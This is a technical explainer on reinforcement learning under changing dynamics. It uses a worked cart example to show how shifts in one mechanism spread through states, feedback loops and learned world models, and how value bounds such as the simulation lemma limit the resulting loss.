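# Reinforcement learning in changing environments: how shifts in the dynamics spread, and how policies can withstand them

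## What is a non-stationary environment in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At every step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Researchers have trained game players, robot controllers and recommender systems this way. Most of the theory assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed. In a non-stationary environment, the way actions lead to outcomes, or the reward for those outcomes, changes over time. Choi, Yeung and Zhang gave the example of an elevator in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (1999). Passengers arrive at different rates in the morning rush, the evening rush and the hours between, so a controller that has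 learned one arrival pattern soon has to handle another.

### The Markov decision process

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review of agents that never stop learning, defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics P(s' | s, a), the reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the past only through the current state and action.

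A policy π(a | s) is the rule by which the agent chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent wants a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with the reward k steps further on multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under the policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

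V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ( r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s' | s, a) · V(s') )

The assumption of stationarity is easy to miss here because it appears only as the lack of a time index on P and r. Since neither changes, a state has the same value at every time step, and the same function V can appear on both sides. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add the index, writing the transition dynamics as Pₜ and the rewards as rₜ. The value function at time t then depends on a different function, the value function at time t + 1. In a fixed MDP with discounting, there is always an optimal policy that maps states to actions in the same way at every time step. When P and r depend on time, the best policy in general has to change with time as well.

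Learning has the same problem. An agent estimates values, or the dynamics themselves, by pooling experience from many moments, which only makes sense if the environment's rules stayed the same throughout.

### A cart with a motor that can weaken

A very small system is enough to make most of this concrete. A cart moves along a straight track. Its state consists of its position p and its velocity v, and the action a is a motor command between −1 and 1. From one step to the next,

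v' = 0.9v + g·a
p' = p + v

where the prime marks the value at the next step. The factor 0.9 is drag: a coasting cart loses a tenth of its speed per step. The number g is the motor gain, the speed that a full command adds. At v = 2 and a = 1, a healthy motor with g = 1 gives v' = 2.8, and a worn one with g = 0.5 gives v' = 2.3. The reward could be anything, for instance minus the distance to some target. While g stays constant, the cart is an ordinary MDP with state (p, v). When g changes, it is not.

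### What changes, when, and whether the agent can tell

In principle, every part of the formalism can change. Khetarpal and colleagues call the set of changing parts the scope of the non-stationarity, which can include the states, actions, rewards, transition dynamics, and the way the environment produces observations. Most research has studied only changes in the dynamics and rewards. On the cart, a weaker motor changes the dynamics, a new target changes the reward, a miscalibrated speedometer changes the observations, and swapped motor wires change what the actions do.

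These categories overlap. Swapping the wires turns a into −a, which has the same effect in the velocity equation as turning g into −g. If the speedometer shows half the true speed, the displayed velocity follows v' = 0.9v + 0.5g·a, exactly as if the motor had lost half its gain. The two faults can be told apart only by the position, which changes twice as much per step as the displayed velocity indicates when the speedometer is wrong. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) makes the general point that an agent can face non-stationarity because of its own imperfect perception, even when the physics stays the same.

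Khetarpal and colleagues also distinguish changes by what drives them. Passive changes happen regardless of the agent's actions, such as a battery degrading with age, while active changes result from those actions, such as a motor overheating when the agent pushes it hard. Many formal models assume that change is passive, which is convenient but, at least for machinery, often doubtful.

Changes can be abrupt or gradual. An abrupt change happens at a change point, as when the cart's gain is 1 until step 100 and 0.5 afterwards. A gradual change happens over many steps, and theorists usually limit its speed. Lecarpentier and Rachelson require that the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions at two times be at most a constant L times the time between them. This distance is roughly how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The cart has no randomness,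 so the distance is the difference in gain times the size of the command. For a command of size 1, a gain that falls by 0.001 per step gives L = 0.001. The abrupt drop from 1 to 0.5 requires L = 0.5, which would also allow the gain to change by as much as 5 over the next ten steps. In discrete time, the assumption therefore technically covers abrupt changes, but the bound they require is too loose to be of much use.

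Changes can also recur, as rush hours do. When a pattern returns, old experience becomes useful again, but an agent that tracks only the latest conditions has to relearn the pattern from scratch each time, as Choi and colleagues pointed out.

It also matters whether the change comes between episodes or during one, where an episode is one run from a starting state to a reset. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey agents that adapt from their interaction history without updating their parameters. They argue that a benchmark mainly tests generalization if it changes the task only between episodes and describes the new task clearly at the start. A change during an episode is a different problem, because the agent's memory then holds evidence about two sets of rules and nothing marks the boundary between them.

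The last distinction is how visible a change is to the agent. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation toolkit for changing environments, separates whether the agent learns that something changed from whether it learns the new value. The simulator can send the agent a flag that a change occurred, with or without the size of the change. It can also supply a current model of the environment for planning, but never a forecast. Of the eleven earlier formal models tabulated in the paper, six assume that the agent is notified of a change, and only two assume that it knows the new parameters. In the cart example, the agent would normally get no notice that the motor had worn, and could find out only by pushing the cart and observing its velocity.

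### Turning a changing environment into a fixed one

Adding time to the state turns any MDP with time-dependent dynamics or rewards into a larger MDP whose dynamics and rewards are fixed. Khetarpal and colleagues state this standard technique as a proposition. For example, the dynamics at step 100 and at step 101 become separate entries in one transition table.

Time is rarely the most informative variable to add to the state. For the cart, it is more natural to add g, which makes the state (p, v, g). The equation v' = 0.9v + g·a is then a fixed function of the state and action, and a second rule describes how g changes. For example, g might keep its value with probability 0.99 and otherwise switch between 1 and 0.5. Both rules stay fixed even as g changes. But the agent sees only p and v, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose state the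 agent sees only in part.

In a POMDP the agent acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state given everything it has seen so far. If the cart is at v = 2 and the agent applies a = 1, a next velocity of 2.8 means the gain was 1, and 2.3 means it was 0.5. With a = 0 the next velocity is 1.8 in both cases, so the agent learns nothing about the motor. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) has an abstract version of this, in which two situations have the same outcome under the action "wait" and different outcomes under the action "use". An agent that always waits never learns which situation it is in. It may therefore be worth pushing a coasting cart slightly just to test the motor, and it may be right to act differently at two moments with the same p and v because their histories differ.

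Rewriting the problem this way makes the whole system stationary, so it has well-defined long-run behavior and theorists can analyze convergence in the usual way. It also makes clear that the agent is missing the hidden parameters. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* that if the agent knew these parameters, they and the state would together form a fully observable MDP, and standard algorithms would apply. Much of the field consists of attempts to estimate the hidden parameters well enough to get close to that situation.

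Enlarging the state doesn't make the problem easier, because it moves the difficulty from the changing dynamics to the rule for how the hidden variable changes. Adding time to the state helps when episodes restart from the same date, because the agent can visit step 100 again and again. If the agent has only one run, each moment comes once, so no enlarged state repeats and the agent has no repeated samples to average over. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe this as the impossibility of exploring along the time axis. A learning method therefore has to assume some regularity in the change. Choi and colleagues call learning without any such regularity "an impossible task", which seems right, because experience is worthless if tomorrow's rules are unrelated to today's.

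Even with a good rule, these problems can require a great deal of computation and data. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) reports a 2012 result by Chadès and colleagues that POMDPs of this restricted type are PSPACE-complete to solve. This puts them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no one knows an efficient general algorithm. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) studies an agent that meets one of several MDPs in each episode without being told which, and proves that the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. Efficient learning becomes possible if the agent is told after each episode which MDP it was in. Both hardness results describe worst cases, and the cart problem is much easier.

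A more mundane risk is that the agent models the wrong hidden variable. Suppose the cart's drag factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while the motor's gain g stays at 1. At v = 2 and a = 1, the next velocity is 2.6. An agent whose model allows only the gain to vary will conclude that g = 0.8. It will then predict too low a velocity when the cart starts from rest, because the motor still adds 1 to the velocity.

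### Hidden modes, hidden parameters, contexts

Several well-known models lie between the plain MDP and the general POMDP, and they differ mostly in how they let the hidden variable move.

The hidden-mode MDP of Choi and colleagues has a small number of modes, each an MDP, and the environment switches among them at random, regardless of what the agent does. With M modes, N states and K actions, this leaves N²MK + M² parameters to estimate, against M²N²K for the equivalent POMDP. For their test problem, a pair of traffic lights with 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, the counts are 393 and 1,152. In those 1999 experiments, the hidden-mode model needed less data and less time to train than the POMDP, and its training finished on problems with several hundred states where the POMDP's did not.

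Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the list of modes with a few continuous parameters, such as the weight and length of a bat that a robot swings. The parameters stay fixed during a task and the agent knows when a new task begins, so it has to estimate their values but not detect when they change. In later versions, Xie and colleagues let the parameters drift from episode to episode according to a rule the agent can learn, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets them change within an episode.

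The dynamics of an environment can change without changing the optimal policy. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of the pole in cart-pole, the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and observed that the optimal policy was still to push left when the pole falls left.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) was motivated by website visitors, whose age or location affects how they browse. The context determines the MDP and stays fixed for the whole visit. Including it in the state is valid but clumsy, because no transition leads from one context to another and the state space splits into disconnected parts. The agent loses some reward on each new visit until it has identified the context, so its total loss relative to an all-knowing agent grows in proportion to the number of visits. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete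 Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) covers contexts that evolve on their own or respond to the agent. These papers use "context" for the hidden variable itself, but elsewhere, and from here on, it means the recent experience from which a policy infers the current dynamics.

### Causal graphs, masks and interventions

A hidden variable that selects a whole MDP leaves out something that is obvious on the cart: a worn motor alters one equation and leaves the other alone. To express this, one splits the state into separate variables. In a factored MDP, as Khetarpal and colleagues define it, the transition probability is a product with one term per state variable, and each term depends only on that variable's direct causes. Each term is a mechanism. (Some methods go on to give the mechanisms their own hidden change factors, and others treat the environment as a mixture of sub-environments.)

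A causal graph shows the same information with arrows. For one time step of the cart, put p, v, a and g on the left and p' and v' on the right. The only arrows run from p and v to p', and from v, a and g to v'. A mask represents the arrows into one variable, with a one for each input that has an arrow and a zero for each that doesn't. With the visible inputs in the order (p, v, a), the mask of p' is (1, 1, 0) and the mask of v' is (0, 1, 1). In 2013, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris used similar zero-or-one filters to mark which hidden parameter affects which state variable under which action. The filter for the cart's gain would be 1 for velocity and 0 for position when the command is nonzero, and 0 for both when it is zero.

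An intervention is an outside change to one mechanism that leaves the others unchanged. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) presents the textbook version, in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value, written do(a = 1), and asks what follows. Halving the gain is a milder intervention on the velocity mechanism. It changes a coefficient in the equation but leaves both masks the same. If the motor fails completely (g = 0), the arrow from a to v' disappears and the mask of v' becomes (0, 1, 0).

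Setting a variable can lead to very different conclusions from observing it when a hidden common cause, an unobserved variable, affects two observed ones. Suppose the track has slopes that slow the cart by h, so that with g = 1 the velocity follows v' = 0.9v + a − h. A human driver who can see the slopes always pushes just hard enough to cancel them, so a = h. In the driver's log, v' equals 0.9v at every step, whatever the push, and the motor appears to do nothing. An agent that chose its pushes at random would measure the true gain. An unseen, slowly drifting g is also a hidden common cause because it affects both this step's velocity and the next one's, so p and v alone are no longer a Markov state.

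Data can settle such questions only if the answers are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them under stated assumptions. Zeng and colleagues explain that methods which rely on statistical independence typically recover only a class of graphs that fit the data equally well, and that many of these methods assume there are no hidden common causes. Time order helps because the next step cannot affect the current one. If no variable affects another within the same step, the direction of every possible arrow is known, and only whether the arrow exists is uncertain.

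The policy that collects the data can still make it impossible to identify the dynamics. If a cart's policy always brakes with a = −0.4v, a cart with drag factor 0.9 and gain 1 follows v' = 0.5v, and so does a cart with drag factor 0.7 and gain 0.5. No amount of data from that policy can distinguish the two carts, but a few pushes that depart from the braking rule would.

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, so that an agent can plan by trying out actions in the model first. Many world models compress observations into their own hidden state, and *Adaptive World Models* (2024) notes that such models could in theory represent a slowly changing task in that state. But a world model can predict accurately without learning the correct causal arrows. If trained on the human driver's log, it would predict every velocity in that log perfectly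 while giving the motor no effect, and it would fail as soon as an agent used it to choose its own push.

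## How does a change in one part of the dynamics spread to other variables?

When the cart's motor wears, only the velocity equation changes, but the cart soon ends up in the wrong place too. A fault can spread to other variables in two senses. It may damage other mechanisms, as when a slipping belt overheats the bearing beside it, or the other mechanisms may work as before but receive different inputs. The cart is an example of the second. Its position equation, p' = p + v, still holds when the motor is worn, but the velocities it adds are smaller.

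So only one mechanism has changed, but the distributions of both variables have changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Tackling Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning via Causal-Origin Representation* that non-stationarity can propagate and accumulate through causal relationships. This can clearly happen to distributions, but the standard causal assumption is that a change in one mechanism does not change the others.

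### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates this assumption with weather stations. Altitude A affects average annual temperature T. If Austria's stations stand at different altitudes from Switzerland's, the two countries' data will differ, but P(T | A), which describes how altitude produces temperature, should be nearly the same in both. The joint distribution equals both P(A) · P(T | A) and P(T) · P(A | T). Only P(A) differs between the countries in the first factorization, while both factors generally differ in the second because P(A | T) doesn't describe a physical process.

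Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Schölkopf and colleagues state it, changing one mechanism doesn't change any other, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. The variables can still be strongly dependent. For example, a cart that started from rest and is now moving fast has usually also gone far, even though its speed and position have separate equations.

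According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in a few mechanisms, not all of them. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) proved that if this holds, their method of comparing data from different environments recovers the entire causal graph with high probability.

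Independence doesn't imply sparsity, though, because mechanisms that can change separately may still often change together. A cold night thickens the grease in the cart's bearings and weakens its battery. Both effects fall within the velocity equation, so on the cart this counts as a change to one mechanism, but on a robot with twelve joints the same cold would alter twelve velocity equations. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) assumes only that each elementary action changes at most one mechanism. That seems a safer assumption, and it leaves open how many mechanisms a cold night changes.

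Sparsity also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a logger records x = p + v and y = p − v instead of position p and velocity v. They contain the same information, but the term g·a now appears in the equations for both x' and y', so a worn motor alters two mechanisms. Whether shifts are sparse in a given system is therefore an empirical question, and researchers have measured this in some simulators.

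### The worn cart, step by step

Two carts start at rest at p = 0 and receive the same constant command, a = 1. One cart's motor works normally (gain g = 1), and the other's gain has just fallen to 0.8.

| Step | Velocity, g = 1 | Velocity, g = 0.8 | Velocity gap | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.52 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.17 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
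| 4 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 0.82 | 1.81 |

The two carts' velocities differ after one step, but their positions differ only after two, because the first position update uses the starting velocity, which was zero for both.

At each step, drag reduces the velocity gap by a tenth and the weak motor adds 0.2, so after t steps the gap is 2(1 − 0.9ᵗ). It levels off at 2, where these two changes cancel. The position gap grows at each step by the current velocity gap, so after t steps it is 2t − 20(1 − 0.9ᵗ), which never levels off. After 50 steps it is about 80 and growing by almost 2 per step.

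The relative gap between the carts doesn't grow. The worn cart has 80 percent of the healthy cart's velocity at every step, and from step 2 on it has covered 80 percent of the distance. Whether the fault counts as accumulating depends on whether the ratio or the difference matters for the task. If the cart has to stop at a certain point, the difference matters.

### Path length and path strength

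The same bookkeeping works for any dynamics. Write the next state as f(s, a, θ), where θ is the parameter that changed, such as the gain, and hold the actions fixed for now. A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. Let Fₖ be the Jacobian of f with respect to the state at step k, which gives the effect of a small change in each state variable on each variable one step later. Let bₖ be the direct effect of θ on the state at step k. The total effect on the state at step T is then

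ds_T/dθ = Σₖ F_{T−1} · … · F_{k+1} · Fₖ · bₖ

with k running from 1 to T, and no Jacobians in the last term. At each step the parameter makes a fresh contribution, and the later Jacobians carry it forward. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, derive a sum of this form for any repeated computation, with neural network training and physics simulation among their examples.

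For the cart, F has the rows (1, 1) for position and (0, 0.9) for velocity, and b is (0, 1) when a = 1. Multiplying Jacobians is equivalent to following arrows through the causal graph. Three steps after a disturbance to the velocity, the effect can have reached the position along three paths. It can pass to the position in the first step and stay there, with strength 1, or it can remain in the velocity for one step first, with strength 0.9, or for two steps, with strength 0.81. These strengths add up to 2.71, which is the entry of F³ in the position row and velocity column.

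The length of the shortest path to a variable determines the earliest time a change can affect it. In a chain of twenty variables where each affects only the next, a change to the first variable's mechanism can't reach the last before step 20. The size of the effect depends on the strengths along the paths. If every arrow in that chain has strength 0.5, the effect on the last variable is about half a million times smaller than on the first, and with strength 2 it is about half a million times larger. A mask shows only which entries of the Jacobian may be nonzero, so it is enough to work out when a change could first arrive, but not whether the effect would be large enough to notice.

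If the Jacobian is the same at every step, its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, determine the long-run behavior. Effects fade if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in size and grow exponentially if any is above 1. The cart has an eigenvalue of 0.9, which makes velocity disturbances fade, and an eigenvalue of 1, which makes displacements persist.

In most robots the Jacobian varies with the state, and contact with the ground can make it vary wildly. Metz and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated four-legged robot and plotted the loss against small changes in its parameters. The loss varied smoothly over a few simulation steps, but over longer runs it became extremely sensitive to tiny changes. The derivative is still correct in that case, but it only predicts the effect of minute changes in the parameters.

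Sensitivities also grow near the border between recovery and failure. *Determining Disturbance Recovery Conditions by Inverse Sensitivity Minimization* (2025) shows this for a generator connected to a power grid. The sensitivity of the generator's frequency to its mechanical power rises steeply as that power approaches the level beyond which the generator no longer recovers from a fault. Close to such a border, a tiny change in a parameter can determine whether the system recovers, and linear estimates are of little use.

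### When the policy responds

So far the command was constant, so nothing that happened to the cart could affect it. But a policy normally responds to the state. Suppose the cart should stay at p = 0 and the policy is a = −k·p, which pushes it back in proportion to its distance from that point. This adds an arrow from position to action and closes a loop in which the action affects the velocity, the velocity affects the position, and the position affects the next action.

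Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, write the Jacobian of such a loop as f_x + f_u·π_x. The first term is the open-loop Jacobian. The second is the effect of the action on the next state, multiplied by the effect of the state on the action. For the cart, the rows become (1, 1) and (−gk, 0.9). In the open loop, the gain affected only the size of the fresh contribution at each step. It now also appears in the Jacobian, so it helps determine whether disturbances grow or fade.

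The eigenvalues λ of the new matrix solve

λ² − 1.9λ + 0.9 + gk = 0

and both are smaller than 1 in size only if g·k lies between 0 and 0.1. For all but very small values of g·k the cart swings back and forth around the target, and on average each step multiplies the size of the swings by the square root of 0.9 + gk.

With k = 0.08 and the healthy motor, the factor is 0.990, so the swings halve about every 69 steps. With the worn motor (g = 0.8, or 20 percent less power), it is 0.982, and they halve about every 38 steps. The cart settles faster with the worn motor because the policy was pushing too hard for a system with so little drag. A stronger motor with g = 1.3 makes the loop unstable. The factor rises to 1.002, and the swings double about every 350 steps. The command reaches its limit of 1 at p = 12.5, and the swings would stop growing only somewhat beyond that point.

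Shah and Tiomkin prove that, by their measure, disturbances grow no faster under optimal feedback than when the same system follows a fixed sequence of commands. They point out that this guarantee may not cover other policies, including neural networks. It also assumes that the feedback is optimal for the current dynamics, and a change in the dynamics undermines that assumption.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) builds a proof around a similar mismatch. The paper considers two systems, each with an expert policy that stabilizes it but not the other. A learner sees demonstrations but too little data to tell which system it faces. Both systems would settle down if the learner did nothing. The paper proves that the error in operation of any smooth, deterministic policy the learner adopts can exceed the best achievable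 error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the length of the task. The dynamics in this proof are unknown but fixed, but a policy whose environment changes from one such system to the other faces much the same problem, even if it was trained without mistakes.

Engineers can use the sensitivity equations to reduce this effect. In *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transport with Quadruped Robots*, Teimoorzadeh, Pretto and colleagues (2026) worked with a four-legged robot that carries a loose cylinder on its back. The controller assumes values for the cylinder's mass and friction that may be wrong. The researchers split the rate at which the error grows into the effect that passes through the state, the effect that passes through the controller's response, and the direct effect of the wrong parameter. They then chose the motion with the smallest total sensitivity. The cylinder slid about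 50 percent less than with a motion that kept its orientation fixed, and about 30 percent less than with a straight-line motion.

Feedback can also hide a change. Suppose the cart is on a slope that subtracts 0.08 from its velocity at each step, again with k = 0.08. With the healthy motor, it comes to rest at p = −1, where the command of 0.08 exactly balances the slope. If the gain then drops to 0.8, the cart slides back and stops at p = −1.25, with a command of 0.1. Someone who compares only the two resting states would see that the position and command changed while the velocity stayed at zero, although only the velocity mechanism changed.

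A variable shows perfect adaptation when it responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its old value. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) found this in models of a filling bathtub, a viral infection and a chemical reaction, and showed that it can lead causal discovery algorithms to draw arrows in the wrong direction. It is therefore worth recording the variables just after the change, before the system settles.

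### Different states, and hidden causes

When the loop changes, the policy operates in different states. Starting from rest at p = 10 on a level track with k = 0.08, the healthy cart swings through to about −9.0 and reaches a top speed of 2.7. With g = 0.8 it reaches −8.0 and a top speed of 2.3, and with g = 1.3 it reaches −10.3 and a top speed of 3.3. The policy is the same in all three cases. If it were a neural network trained only on runs like the healthy cart's, its commands at speeds above 2.7 would be extrapolations.

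The same kind of shift happens during ordinary training, when the policy changes but the dynamics do not. *Live in the Moment* (2022) plotted the states and actions that successive policies visited in two simulated running tasks and found very different distributions. If the dynamics change while an agent is still learning, the two causes can combine. The new dynamics lead the agent to new states, and it updates its policy on them, which again changes the states it visits.

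This makes it hard to tell from data which mechanism changed, and an unrecorded cause makes it harder. If nobody measures the slope of the track, then on a stretch where the slope reduces velocity by 0.3 at each step, a healthy cart under full command looks like a cart with g = 0.7.

*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts, which are changes in a variable's mechanism given all its causes, from observed shifts, which are changes given only its recorded causes. In the paper's example, X = αZ + γW + noise, where W is recorded and Z is hidden. If the average of Z moves from 0 to δ, the expected value of X at any given W moves by αδ, while the distribution of W stays the same. If Z also affects other recorded variables, their mechanisms will seem to change at the same time.

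Their algorithm infers a hidden influence when the same group of variables seems to change together in one environment after another. This only works if genuine changes are sparse and independent, which Nanavati and colleagues assume, so the method can't also test the sparsity hypothesis. If cold nights regularly weakened the same twelve joints, the algorithm might well report a hidden common cause. That would be fair if temperature counts as one of the variables, but misleading if the question is which joints have changed.

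Keeping only some of the records can have a similar effect. If an engineer keeps only the runs in which the cart got beyond a certain distance, raising that distance will change the relations between variables in the remaining data, even though the cart is the same. A shift in a hidden cause shows up in the variables it affects directly, while a shift in the selection rule typically shows up in the variable used for selection and in everything upstream of it.

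### One-off disturbances, lasting changes and prediction errors

Suppose a single gust of wind reduces a healthy cart's velocity by 0.2 while the command stays constant. The velocity gap then shrinks by a tenth at every step, and the cart ends up 2 units short of where it would have been. The worn motor in the table causes the same loss of 0.2 at every step, like a new gust each time, so the velocity gap settles at 2 and the position gap grows without limit. With stable feedback, the cart recovers completely from a gust, but a constant slope leaves it permanently off target.

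Much of the evidence on trained policies concerns one-off disturbances. Researchers measure their effect with the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which the distance between two almost identical runs grows. A negative value means that the runs converge. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured it for three standard learning algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. Without control, the exponent was zero on every task. Two of the algorithms made it negative on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but all three produced positive exponents on the walking and running tasks. In one walking task, two runs whose starting torso angles differed by less than a thousandth of a degree were clearly different after about 50 steps. These policies earned high rewards on average, so reward alone doesn't show whether a policy is sensitive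 to small disturbances.

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) then fine-tuned trained policies to follow their own best recorded run in every observed variable. For a simulated humanoid that had learned to walk using the SAC algorithm, the exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.003. It fell in most other cases too, although it remained slightly positive in all of them. A low exponent doesn't prove that a policy is good, since some of the lowest values came from humanoids that had barely learned to stand.

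It also does not show that a policy will withstand a lasting change, because these experiments do not change the dynamics. With k = 0.08, the healthy cart has an exponent of about −0.01 and every small disturbance dies out, but the same policy fails with the stronger motor.

Errors in a world model's predictions accumulate in almost the same way. Suppose an agent learned its model when the gain g was 1, and g has since fallen to 0.8. Under full command, the model's prediction five steps ahead will be off by 0.82 in velocity and 1.81 in position, as in the table. The model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so from the second step on it starts from a state that is already wrong, as *SkyJEPA* (2026) explains for models of flying drones.

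If the model adds an error of at most ε in each step, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most L, then the error after H steps is at most ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). This is in line with the growth rate that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives for this problem. With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the prediction. With L = 1.1, the bound is about 11.6 after 50 steps. The textbook also warns that an agent that plans with a flawed model may choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

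Measurements generally show that prediction errors depend heavily on the underlying dynamics. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) found that, of the factors it examined, unstable dynamics correlated most strongly with large prediction errors. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one model's error was low over short horizons but grew exponentially over long ones, while the errors of three other models changed less. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

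Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models that predict both the state of each node in a network and the links between nodes. An error about a node can cause an error about a link, and the reverse, forming a closed loop like the cart's, but inside a model. Suppose that each kind of error, on its own, shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, and that each also passes on a fifth of its size to the other. By their formula, the combined growth factor is 1.1, so errors that would fade separately can grow when they feed each other.

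The number and strength of the paths limit how far an error could grow, but in their experiments these limits didn't predict how far it did grow. They tested seven types of network with 50 nodes each. Their theory allows the most amplification when every node is linked to every other, but that network had the lowest median error after 32 steps, and none of its predictions diverged. A simple chain, where the theory allows the least amplification, had the highest median error.

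*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the remedies and concludes that several help but none eliminates the problem. One remedy is to return regularly to observed data instead of relying on one long chain of predictions. This works well for the cart. Each time the agent observes the true state, the error in its outdated model's next prediction is again only 0.2 for velocity and zero for position, because the position equation is still correct. But if the cart is already 1.81 units short, the agent still needs a different command to make up the distance, since observing the cart doesn't move it.

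## How much can a small change in the dynamics cost?

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a state. At each step it stays there with probability q, and otherwise it leaves and receives no further reward. With discount factor γ, the value of the state satisfies V = 1 + γqV, so V = 1/(1 − γq). If γ = 0.99, the value is 100 at q = 1 and about 50.3 at q = 0.99, so lowering q by one percentage point roughly halves the value. If q stayed at 1 and the reward fell from 1 to 0.99, the value would only drop to 99.

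### A bound on the difference in value

The general result behind this example is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. It compares the value of one policy under two sets of dynamics, P and P̂. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both cases, and that in every state the change moves at most a share δ of the probability from some next states to others. In the example, δ is 0.01. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves

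V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σₛ′ (P(s' | s) − P̂(s' | s)) · V(s') + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s' | s) · (V(s') − V̂(s'))

where P and P̂ already include the policy's choice of action. The first sum is the direct effect of the change on the next step. At worst, a share δ of the probability moves from states worth 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, to states worth nothing, so this term is at most γδ/(1 − γ). The second sum carries forward the differences from later steps. If D is the largest difference in any state, this term is at most γD. Hence D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives

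D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and here it is 100. It appears in the bound once because a single wrong transition can lose all the reward still to come, and again because a wrong transition can happen at every step. An error in the reward affects only the step where it occurs, so the total loss is at most the size of the error times the effective horizon. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error a wrong model causes at each step into two parts. One comes from predicting the wrong reward in the states the system actually reaches, and the other from predicting the wrong states.

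For the example, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, about twice the true loss of 49.7. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain the excess. The derivation charges for a fresh 1 percent of all runs at every step, although a run that has already left the state can't leave it again. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability on which the two predicted distributions of states agree. At least a fraction 1 − δ of it survives each step. In the example, 37 percent is left after 100 steps, when the simpler count would have reached zero. Adding up the possible losses on the remainder gives

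D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

No better bound is possible under the same assumptions, and Lobel and Parr prove this with essentially the two-state example above.

| Share of probability moved (γ = 0.99) | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The last figure in the middle column is useless, since no policy can lose more than 100. The table also shows that a change counts as small only if δ is small compared with 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a δ of 0.01 reduces the value only from 10 to about 9.2.

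Both bounds use the largest change at any state, even one the policy rarely visits. The survey also gives a bound that averages the model's error over its training data and adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

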